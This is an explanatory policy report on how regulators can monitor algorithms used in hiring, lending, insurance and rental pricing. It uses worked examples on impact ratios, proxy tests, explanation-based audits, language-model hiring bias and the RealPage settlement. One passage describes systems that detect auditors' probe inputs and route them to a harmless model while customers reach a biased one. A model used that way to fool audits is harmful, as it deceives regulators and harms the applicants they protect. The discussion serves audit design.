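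Missing race data can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 white applicants and 85 of 200 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. The tool also advances 40 of another 100 applicants who did not state their race. If 60 of those 100 are white and 40 are Black, the ratio depends on which of them advanced. If all 40 who advanced are white, it falls to about 0.68, which fails.

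| Assumption about the 100 applicants | White selection rate | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 200 of 400 (50%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| 30 white and 10 Black applicants advanced | 230 of 460 (50%) | 95 of 240 (39.6%) | 0.79 |
| 20 white and 20 Black applicants advanced | 220 of 460 (47.8%) | 105 of 240 (43.8%) | 0.91 |

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the true figure could be from the published one. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

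*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The lower figure is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and none advanced, and the upper figure is the rate if they all belong to it and all advanced. In the example, the Black selection rate is between 85/300 = 28.3% and 185/300 = 61.7%. If the white rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio is between 0.57 and 1.23, a range too wide to support any conclusion.

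With these bounds, 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. They concede that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants will not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools discriminate, but even under the milder assumption, a regulator could not tell whether the true value was above or below 0.8 for more than a quarter of the ratios.

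Auditors must report how many applicants they left out, but not how many of those advanced. Gerchick and colleagues propose an inexpensive change to the law that would require auditors to publish the second figure too. In the example, knowing that 40 of the 100 omitted applicants advanced narrows the range to between 0.65 and 1.04.

### Small groups

A small sample can hide a gap even when the auditor knows every applicant's race and sex. Suppose that in the long run a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, a true ratio of 0.7. If 20 men and 20 women apply, the measured ratio will by chance be 0.8 or more about 37% of the time. With 1,000 of each, that happens less than 1% of the time.

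A small sample also lets an employer plausibly dismiss a low ratio as luck. Pooling several employers' records solves this problem but hides differences between them.

The city lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers used this exception to leave out about a fifth of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' study, most of them for Indigenous groups. The rule does a poor job of identifying samples that are too small. It allows an auditor to ignore a group of 199 in an audit of 10,000 applicants, although a group that size is large enough to reveal a serious gap. It requires a ratio for a group of 10 in an audit of 500.

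### The city's own checks

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces New York City's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

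According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the possible violations concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. None of these is a finding of discrimination. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so the review did not cover employers that posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and so gains from stricter enforcement.

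The department missed the problems partly because it did not follow its own procedures. According to DLA Piper, it had not used its formal enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. These lapses would have weakened enforcement of any kind of rule.

The department also waited for complaints but received only two in the period under review, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The Comptroller's staff found one reason when they called the city's 311 helpline posing as applicants. Of their calls about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. Even with better call handling, applicants would rarely know that software had rejected them and could not see how it treated anyone else.

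The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to look for violators without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

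The city's approach has changed somewhat this year under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

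The rules look likely to stay as they are for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, lists changes for many kinds of business but none for hiring tools. A bill in the City Council would create an office with its own online portal for complaints about AI. The council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. More staff could fix the careless reviews, but the law would still let each employer decide whether it is covered.

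### Inferring race from a name and address

Employers can ask applicants for their race, but lenders outside the mortgage market usually have no record of it, so a regulator who wants to compare approval rates by race has to estimate it. The standard method combines surname and address. Census figures show how often people with a given surname belong to each group, and what share of each group lives in a given neighborhood. The method multiplies these two figures for each group, then rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 100%.

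Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or white, and that 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 6 in every 1,000 of the region's Black residents and 1 in every 1,000 of its white residents. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighborhood rate gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.6) = 80%.

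Which applicants the method misclassifies matters more than how many. Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 white applicants and 55 of 100 Black applicants, so the true ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.79. Half the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighborhoods, and the lender approves 20 of those 50. It approves 35 of the other 50, who live elsewhere, as do all the white applicants. If the method labels everyone in the mostly Black neighborhoods as Black and everyone else as white, the regulator sees a Black approval rate of 40% and a white rate of 105 out of 150, or 70%. The measured ratio is 0.57, so the regulator overstates the gap.

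If the method instead mislabels a random fifth of each group, the regulator counts 58 approvals among 100 applicants labeled Black and 67 among 100 labeled white. The ratio is 0.87, so a lender whose true ratio is just below four-fifths appears to pass. The direction of the error depends on how approval is related to surname and address, which the regulator usually doesn't know.

Federal agencies nevertheless used this method in their 2013 case against the car lender Ally. The method gives a regulator a reason to ask a lender for more information, but it is weak evidence in a dispute over whether a ratio is 0.78 or 0.82.

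### Outcomes that nobody sees

Regulators can calculate approval rates using every applicant, but some measures of fairness require knowing who would have repaid, and a lender learns this only about the people it lent to. The same records can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether a lender's decisions are fair.

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 white applicants, of whom 54 repay, and 40 of 100 Black applicants, of whom 38 repay. The regulator wants to know whether applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. The answer depends on how many of the 40 rejected white applicants and 60 rejected Black applicants would have repaid.

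| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | White applicants who would repay: share approved | Black applicants who would repay: share approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 white, 30 Black | 54 of 64 (84%) | 38 of 68 (56%) |
| 20 white, 5 Black | 54 of 74 (73%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

In the first case the bank rejects many creditworthy Black applicants, and in the second it is stricter with white applicants. The regulator cannot tell from the bank's files which case is real. It could check whether the rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those loans will have had different terms, and some applicants will not have borrowed elsewhere. It could also require the bank to lend to a random sample of people it would normally reject, which would produce the missing data but predictably lead to some defaults.

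Employers have even less evidence about the people they reject, so output rules for hiring tend to rely on selection rates instead, as Local Law 144 does.

Some harm appears too late to be useful evidence. A borrower may default on a mortgage years after a model approved it, and by then the lender may have replaced the model. Other harm can be large in total but too small for any one person to notice. An insurer that overcharges 200,000 customers by $3 a month takes $7.2 million a year from them, but hardly any of them will complain, so a regulator can detect the overcharge only by collecting prices from the insurer.

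### An audit with the lender's full data

Researchers with a lender's own records can avoid several of these obstacles. In December 2025, Coots and colleagues published an audit of about 80,000 personal loans made through a US online lending platform. They used the lender's full data to compare its profits on loans to different groups.

Profit works as a measure of bias because a lender that demands more of women than of men turns away women whose loans would have been modestly profitable, so the loans it does make to women earn more on average. A group whose loans earn less has probably faced an easier standard. The lender sees the profit on every loan it makes, so the comparison doesn't require knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

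Coots and colleagues found that loans to Black borrowers and to men earned less than loans to other groups, which implies that the lender treated Black and male applicants relatively favorably. They traced this to the lender's risk model, which underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Anyone with the predictions and the repayment records can check for such errors. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers in one group a 10% chance of default and 120 of them default, it has underestimated that group's risk.

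Average profits can still mislead regulators. Suppose a bank charges everyone the same interest and lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If half of group A's borrowers have a 98% chance and half have 82%, while all of group B's have 82%, then group A's loans earn more on average even though the bank used one standard. The problem is smaller when lenders charge riskier borrowers more, or when regulators instead compare predictions with repayments within each group.

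Coots and colleagues showed that the lender could correct its model by including race and gender, but US law treats this as disparate treatment, and in this case it would make credit harder for Black applicants to get. If the same lender also approved Black applicants less often than white ones, a regulator who looked at approval rates would press it to approve more of them, but one who looked at profits would conclude that the lender had already been lenient toward them.

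## How well regulators can monitor inputs and design

New York's experience suggests that outputs are hard to monitor, which would favor input rules if inputs were easier to check. The report on the 2019 Harvard workshop relayed the view that they are, but gave no evidence. The difficulty depends on what the regulator has to check. An examiner can read a list of variables in an afternoon, but finding proxies takes data and statistical analysis, and regulators have no agreed method for judging whether a firm designed its model well.

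### Reading the list of variables

To enforce a ban on using marital status, a regulator only has to check whether it is on the bank's list of inputs. This requires no data on applicants.

Lenders already do something similar. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders check their models for discrimination. One specialist said most firms start by reading through the variables, looking for protected characteristics and for anything with no intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A regulator said lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Their models may not use red variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear connection to credit.

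A bank's list of model inputs can be accurate and still mislead, because an entry such as "credit score" comes from another company's model with its own variables. Black and colleagues note that fair lending law covers companies that lend to consumers but not vendors of credit scores, so an examiner may be unable to inspect the vendor's variables. The list is also the bank's own account, so a careful examiner compares it with the code or with the files that the running model receives.

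### Two permitted variables that reveal sex

Proxies that work only in combination are the hardest to spot in a list of inputs. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), by Hilde Weerts and colleagues, gives the example of a school that once admitted only boys. Attendance alone does not reveal an applicant's sex, because later classes included girls, but attendance and graduation year together can.

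Any check that looks at one variable at a time fails in a variation on this example. Suppose a town has two schools. Before 1990, Northside taught only girls and Southside only boys. In 1990 the pupils swapped buildings but the names stayed, so Northside has since taught only boys and Southside only girls. A lender has 400 applicants from the town.

| School | Graduated | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
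| Northside | Before 1990 | 100 | 0 |
| Northside | 1990 or later | 0 | 100 |
| Southside | Before 1990 | 0 | 100 |
| Southside | 1990 or later | 100 | 0 |

Half of the Northside graduates are women, as are half of the Southside graduates, half of the people who graduated before 1990 and half of those who graduated later. Each variable therefore has zero correlation with sex, but an applicant's sex can be determined from the two together. A test of one input at a time, such as the input accountability test, would generally pass both variables.

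Whether the lender's model can use the combination of school and year depends on its form. A scorecard that adds some points for the school and some for the year gives men and women the same average score, because both sexes have the same mix of schools and the same mix of years. A decision tree can split applicants by school and then by year, which separates the women from the men. If the women in the lender's records repaid less often, the tree will score women lower even though sex is not one of its inputs.

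Regulators may also miss discrimination when they read the finished rule. In this town, "reject women" rejects exactly the same people as "reject Northside graduates from before 1990 and Southside graduates from 1990 on". *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves more generally that wherever a proxy exists, someone can construct two equivalent decision processes, at least one of which meets the paper's definition of bias. It also proves that no variable counts as a proxy unless the examiner's background knowledge mentions the protected characteristic. An examiner who didn't know that the schools had swapped sexes in 1990 would see nothing wrong with the rule about schools.

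A regulator could test every pair of variables, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of variables. The 518 variables in Blattner and colleagues' credit-card study make 133,903 pairs and about 23 million groups of three. At the usual 5% significance level, the regulator would flag about 6,700 pairs by chance.

### Testing all the variables together

A joint test avoids this problem. The tester trains a model on records of people whose sex is known, using all the permitted variables at once to predict sex, and measures how well it predicts for people outside those records. In the two-school town, the model would be right every time. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* recommends using the same type of model as the firm does, since a scorecard that adds points would find nothing in that town. Gillis used this kind of test in a mortgage simulation to show that ordinary loan variables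 reveal age and marital status.

A successful prediction shows that the variables contain the information, but the lender's model may not use it. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) describes a way to search a model for combinations of variables that are closely associated with race (by squared correlation) and also account for much of the variation in the model's scores. The paper tests the method on a model that predicted the violent crime rate in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, with race measured as the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest association for a single variable was 0.73. A combination of 58 variables reached 0.85, and its variance was about a third of the variance of the model's predictions. Exempting any one variable made little difference, because the others could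 stand in for it. The method works only for linear models, so it would not catch the decision tree.

Some variables reveal race only at certain values. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, generated data on 10,000 invented people, 20% of whom belonged to a protected group. One variable had a correlation of only 0.02 with membership, although in one range of its values 91% of the people were members. Sharma's test looks for the range with the highest share of members and flags the variable if that share reaches

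*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*),

where *π* is the group's share of the population and *B* is how many times more common that range must be among members than among everyone else. If *B* is 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A single threshold of 95% for every group would be nearly impossible for a small group to reach, so its proxies would go unnoticed. The test examines one variable at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several variables can each pass and still reveal the group together. Sharma also leaves the choice of *B* to the firm, and works for Upstart, the online lender, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

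All these tests need each person's sex or race, and the lack of that information also makes output rules hard to enforce. Using estimates of race weakens a proxy test, as it does a comparison of approval rates. If a method assigns members of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else 10%, a range of values in which 95% of people are members will appear to contain only 86% members, and may fall below the threshold. If the tester estimated race from addresses, testing whether address is a proxy for race is circular.

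The choice of formula can also decide the result of a fairness test. One common test fits a regression of price on the suspected variable, then fits it again with race added. If the variable's coefficient shifts, the variable was partly standing in for race. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) applied this test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The standard formula flagged none of them, because it treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices, and so overstates the uncertainty about the shift. The corrected formula found a statistically significant shift at all 34, and at 16 the shift exceeded their 10% threshold. They present this as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer, because the quotes were for a single type of driver and the data on race described ZIP codes, not people.

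### Judging whether a design was sound

A missing record is the easiest violation of a design-process rule to prove. A trade magazine from The NewsLink Group reports that Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with a lender over AI underwriting, in part because of model overrides without documented guardrails.

Judging records is much harder than checking that they exist. Many lenders told Black and colleagues that they look for a less discriminatory algorithm when a model shows a disparity. Most remove one variable at a time and retrain, while a few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Removing one variable does little when others carry the same information, as in the crime model. A lender that used this weak method and one that searched thoroughly could both truthfully report that they had looked for an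 alternative and found none. To tell them apart, the examiner has to understand the method and may have to repeat the search.

Even then, the examiner may have no standard to apply. One participant described model builders who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of accuracy because the original scored 0.50. One lawyer complained that regulators had given "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on how to test for disparities. Four UK regulators raised a similar problem in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), warning that an audit without agreed standards can provide advice but not assurance.

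Supervision still has some effect on lenders. They told Black and colleagues that regular examinations influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits did, and one lawyer said the firm documents its searches to show examiners that it has been thorough. The interviews cover the period before the CFPB dropped disparate impact from its examinations.

### What an auditor learns from each kind of access

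In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare what an auditor could learn from a system's training data, its training procedure, its basic structure and the finished model. They conclude that the auditor must at least be able to query the finished model, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. A bank could hand over well-balanced training data and still use a model that treats women badly.

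Queries work well when the auditor knows what to look for, such as whether a score changes with the applicant's name, but they are less useful for finding a problem nobody suspects. A model with 40 yes-or-no variables has about 1.1 trillion possible applicant files, so a million queries would cover about one in a million. An auditor with the files of real applicants can focus on the combinations that occur, but the firm has to supply those files.

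The training procedure can reveal a bad design choice that would be hard to spot from queries. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 ranked posts with a formula that gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked Facebook to justify the weight.

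Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need both the model's internal workings and material from outside it, such as code, data, documentation and the firm's own test results. With these, auditors can interpret the model more thoroughly and aim their tests better. For a lender, the options look like this:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
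|---|---|---|
| Queries to the trained model | How it scores any file the auditor submits, and whether changing an entry changes the score | Why a gap exists, and whether the bank looked for a better model |
| Documents | What the bank says it did, who approved it, and which required records are missing | Whether the documents are accurate, and how the model behaves |
| Code and training data | Whether the records are skewed, and whether the bank chose a poor outcome to predict | How the finished model behaves, unless the auditor can retrain it exactly |
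| All of these | Which choice caused a gap, by changing it and retraining | What employees do with the scores |

Documents matter most when liability depends on intent, as it often does under US disparate treatment law. Querying an algorithm could not reveal an email in which a manager proposes a variable because it correlates with race. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes giving agencies access to internal communications and to records of the models a firm trained but did not use.

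They also describe a more demanding level of access, full reproducibility, in which the firm keeps copies of its data, code and computing environment so that an agency can repeat the training or regenerate a decision. Because this takes a lot of storage and labor, they suggest it for systems where mistakes could be dire and for firms that have already deceived a regulator.

### How far to trust an explanation

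A lender that won't share its model may offer an explanation instead, such as a ranking of the variables that mattered most to a score. LIME, one common method, makes many altered copies of an applicant's file, collects the model's scores for them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, another, divides the score among the variables according to how much each one changes it when added to different combinations of the others.

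Such explanations can mislead even when nobody intends it. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), they tend to be less accurate for minority groups, who are often scarce in the training data. Correlated variables also distort explanations because they share the credit. If neighborhood accounts for 30% of a model's decisions but ten variables each carry part of that information, an explanation might give each variable 3%. A regulator who read only the top five variables could miss the neighborhood effect.

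Firms can also deliberately produce reassuring explanations for biased models. The altered files that LIME and SHAP use to test a model often describe implausible people, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. Researchers have built systems that recognize these files and send them to a harmless model, while real applicants go to a biased one. The explanation then describes the harmless model, which the firm never uses on its customers. Researchers have also made a protected characteristic look unimportant in an explanation while the model still relied on it. These demonstrations show that firms could cheat in these ways, but not how often they do.

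The same trick would defeat an audit by queries. Cen and Alur write that the results of such audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor's queries reach the model that customers face. An auditor can check this by submitting copies of past applicants' files and comparing the scores with those the lender recorded at the time. Cohen and colleagues would forbid firms to evade or corrupt such tests.

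*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* concludes that an audit based on this kind of explanation cannot certify a model as fair. An explanation can still give a regulator a reason to investigate. Blattner and colleagues propose letting the regulator choose which variables the explanation covers. This prevents a poor choice of variables but does not stop a firm from substituting another model.

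### When the input is text

All the proxy tests above assume that the model receives a fixed set of fields. But an employer can now ask a language model to rate a candidate from a résumé and an interview transcript. The regulator then has no list of variables to check, and almost anything in the text, such as a women's college or a turn of phrase, may hint at a protected characteristic.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, adapted the résumé experiment to this problem. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, by changing the name, pronouns and other signals. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral scored the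 resulting 6,408 applications from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

The models generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones. They also tended to rate the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than otherwise identical white ones, though the racial gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions to one of OpenAI's models, when they told it to follow anti-discrimination rules, and when they replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

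A regulator could easily enforce a rule against showing names to the model, but removing names and pronouns from the real applications had little effect.

These results do not transfer to other uses. Gaebler and colleagues cite studies that found gaps in the opposite direction, and recommend a separate audit for each application. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, which developers have since replaced with models that may behave differently.

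Changing names also misses subtler cues such as dialect. Sharma cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English because of their dialect alone. Sharma also cites a 2026 study by Kondapally and colleagues, which found that this bias grew when a model compared texts in different dialects side by side. Employers choose among applicants, so an audit that scores each application separately may understate the bias. Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that general-purpose language models cannot meet a requirement to be blind to protected characteristics, in part because the models can infer those characteristics from the text.

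Sharma suggests using a classifier to estimate how strongly a text reveals the applicant's group, then rewriting any text that reveals too much, for example by putting dialect into standard English. Researchers have not thoroughly tested whether such rewriting preserves the meaning, and a mistake could remove some of the applicant's qualifications from the text.

Design review is also harder with language models. An employer that rents a general-purpose model has no training data to show an inspector, and its own contribution to the design may be a page of instructions. But the regulator can still submit paired applications and compare the scores, so the case for testing is stronger with these models.

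### Vendors, trade secrets, updates and staff

The four UK regulators say that developers know more about a system than the companies that buy it, and that those companies know more than the regulator. An inspector who visits a bank may find that nobody there can answer questions about a model the bank bought.

Secrecy also makes monitoring harder. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets in their risk assessments. Regulators that can compel disclosure can monitor much more effectively. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cites an Australian investigation in which the competition regulator inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel search site, and found that the ranking favored hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

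Updates complicate testing before use, and they can also make an inspection of inputs obsolete. A vendor may replace a language model while the employer changes nothing. Huang and Hooker advise auditors to collect all their quotes within a short period and record the model's version. Cohen and colleagues warn that static reports are useless for systems that change continually, and think regulators may sometimes have to watch a system in operation.

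Monitoring inputs and design requires expertise that agencies may lack. Almost any examiner can check a list of variables against a list of banned ones, but a joint proxy test requires a statistician, and judging a search for a less discriminatory algorithm requires someone who could carry out such a search. Cohen and colleagues propose a federal board that would give other agencies technical help.

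### When inputs are easier to monitor

Inputs are easier to monitor than outputs when the rule bans a named fact, the model takes a fixed list of fields, and the regulator can make the firm run the model to confirm the list. A ban on using marital status in a scorecard for car loans meets these conditions. Inputs are also easier to monitor at small firms. An employer with 20 applicants a year has too few for a reliable impact ratio, but an inspector can still read its scoring rule.

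Inputs are harder to monitor than outputs when the rule also covers proxies for race or sex. To find proxies, the regulator needs the applicants' race or sex, their full files and a model that can detect combinations of inputs that act as proxies. To compare approval rates, it needs only the decisions and the data on race or sex. Inputs are also hard to monitor when a language model reads free text, because the regulator cannot list what the model uses.

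A regulator enforcing a design-process rule can easily confirm that the required documents exist. To find out whether the firm did the work well, the regulator has to repeat part of it, and a regulator with the access and staff to do that could also test the trained model directly.

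## The same choice for pricing algorithms

Sellers use software to set prices for gasoline, apartments and goods on Amazon. Regulators worry that this software will make every customer pay more than the competitive price, which is what sellers would charge if they tried to win customers from one another. In loan pricing, the worry is that one group pays more than another. The relevant law for pricing software is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on prices.

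Regulators face much the same choice as in lending. They can limit the data the software uses, restrict its design, or examine the prices and profits that result.

### How software learns to keep prices high

Suppose two gas stations each earn $100 a day when both charge a high price and $60 when both charge a low one. If only one station cuts its price, it earns $150 that day. But if the rival responds by also charging the low price for the next three days, the first station earns $150 + 3 × $60 = $330 over four days, compared with $400 if it had kept its price high. A program that learns from its own profits can learn that the price cut earns less overall, without any agreement or communication between the stations.

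Economists had raised this possibility by about 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), but debate intensified after Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment in 2020. They let two simulated sellers set prices by trial and error, with no knowledge of the market. Prices settled above the competitive level, and when the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut too before both gradually returned to high prices. The sellers took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which led many people to doubt that the result mattered in practice.

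In later experiments, better algorithms reached collusive outcomes faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two identical sellers whose algorithms received only market prices and their own profits. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, which is about five weeks for a seller that changes its price every minute but 137 years for one that changes it daily. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made a one-time price cut unprofitable. Where punishments did not support the high prices, a cut would typically have raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. Demand and costs never changed in the simulations, so learning could be slower in a real market.

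*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some real-market evidence from German gasoline stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software but not when only one did. It also notes that most research concerns markets with two sellers, and that collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers.

High prices that arise this way may be legal. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that the law focuses on explicit agreements and generally allows sellers to reach the same result without one.

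### RealPage and limits on rivals' data

The main US test of an input rule for pricing concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, alleges that landlords gave RealPage confidential records of applications, signed leases and expected occupancy, and that the software used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

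A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats data differently depending on where they came from and whether the software uses them to recommend a rent or to train a model:

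| Data | To recommend a rent | To train a model |
|---|---|---|
| Competing landlords' confidential records | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from a lease in force |
| Data about competitors that a landlord enters itself | Allowed for that landlord | Banned |
| Public data, such as advertised rents | Allowed | Allowed |

RealPage may not use the confidential records to train models that identify local effects, and its existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. The department reasons that old records reveal little about current rents because most leases last 12 months. One exception allows records from a building in another metropolitan area to be used for a building with less than two years of its own history.

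The judgment also changes the software's design. According to the department, the software previously had rules called guardrails that overrode the model and tended to push rents up. Any limit on daily changes must now be the same for increases and decreases, and RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) argues that these limits leave large gaps. The institute, a nonprofit that favors strong antitrust enforcement, points out that a landlord can collect its competitors' confidential plans and enter them into the software. It also says the definitions could be read to ban only data from properties that do not use the pricing software, which would let RealPage keep using its customers' data to advise their competitors. The institute thinks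 other passages favor the stricter reading, but wanted the department to clarify the definitions.

Its more fundamental objection is that sellers can coordinate through a shared formula without sharing data. Suppose RealPage recommended an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord would know that its competitors were probably getting the same advice, so it could safely raise rents by 10%. The settlement makes the advice easier to ignore, but landlords who expect their competitors to follow it still have a reason to follow it too. RealPage can also train its models on detailed public data, such as Zillow's monthly figures.

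The government told the court that the settlement fully resolves its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Whether it does depends on what happens to rents, which the judgment does not require anyone to measure. Its monitor, who serves for three years, can inspect code and training records to check whether RealPage obeys the data limits. The institute asked the department to track rents in the affected cities as well, and to reopen the case if they stayed above the competitive level. The judgment lets the department seek further relief within five years if the settlement has not fully redressed the alleged violations, so the department could add this output check.

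Settlements with landlords add further limits. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge bars the landlord from training its own software on outsiders' confidential data of any age, but lets it license a product that meets the RealPage terms, which allow year-old data. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for Pinnacle, another large apartment manager, describes a requirement that outside vendors certify their software. If a vendor does not, a manager that uses its software gets a court-appointed monitor.

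Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage considers the states' claims moot and that a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument. Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate lawsuit by renters.

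### New York and California

The RealPage judgment leaves states free to impose stricter rules on confidential data, and New York and California passed broader laws in October 2025. New York's law covers residential rents. As enacted, it bans software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them with an algorithm and recommends rents or occupancy levels. It also bars landlords from setting rents based on those recommendations. The ban has no exception for old or public data. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts speech.

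California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The law forbids using one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends, but does not ban these algorithms outright. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a conspiracy claim past the first stage of a lawsuit.

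These rules target software that several sellers share. They would not stop two sellers from reaching high prices with separate programs that learn on their own, as in the experiments. Frick's algorithms needed no confidential data about the other seller, so a ban on such data would have changed nothing.

### Inferring collusion from a seller's results

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging a seller by its own price and sales data. The test asks whether the seller could have earned more by pricing differently. The shortfall is called regret. If *c* is the cost of one unit and *q*(*p*) is average daily sales at price *p*, then

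regret = the largest value of (*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*) over all prices − the average profit the seller earned.

Suppose a shop sells a product that costs it $6 and can charge $8, $9 or $10. Over 100 days, it charges $10 on 80 days, $9 on 10 days and $8 on 10 days, picking the days at random.

| Price | Average sales per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | $120 |
| $9 | 50 | $150 |
| $8 | 60 | $120 |

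The shop earned $123 a day on average. It could have earned $150 by always charging $9, so its regret is $27 a day. A shop that competed for customers would notice this and move to $9. If a shop stays at $10 because it expects its rival to respond to a price cut, the $27 it forgoes still counts against it in the test, because the calculation takes the rival's prices as given.

A seller that prices badly also has regret, and the test does not distinguish it from one that colludes. The follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), interprets the audit as suggesting a per se rule, under which antitrust law condemns conduct without examining its actual effects.

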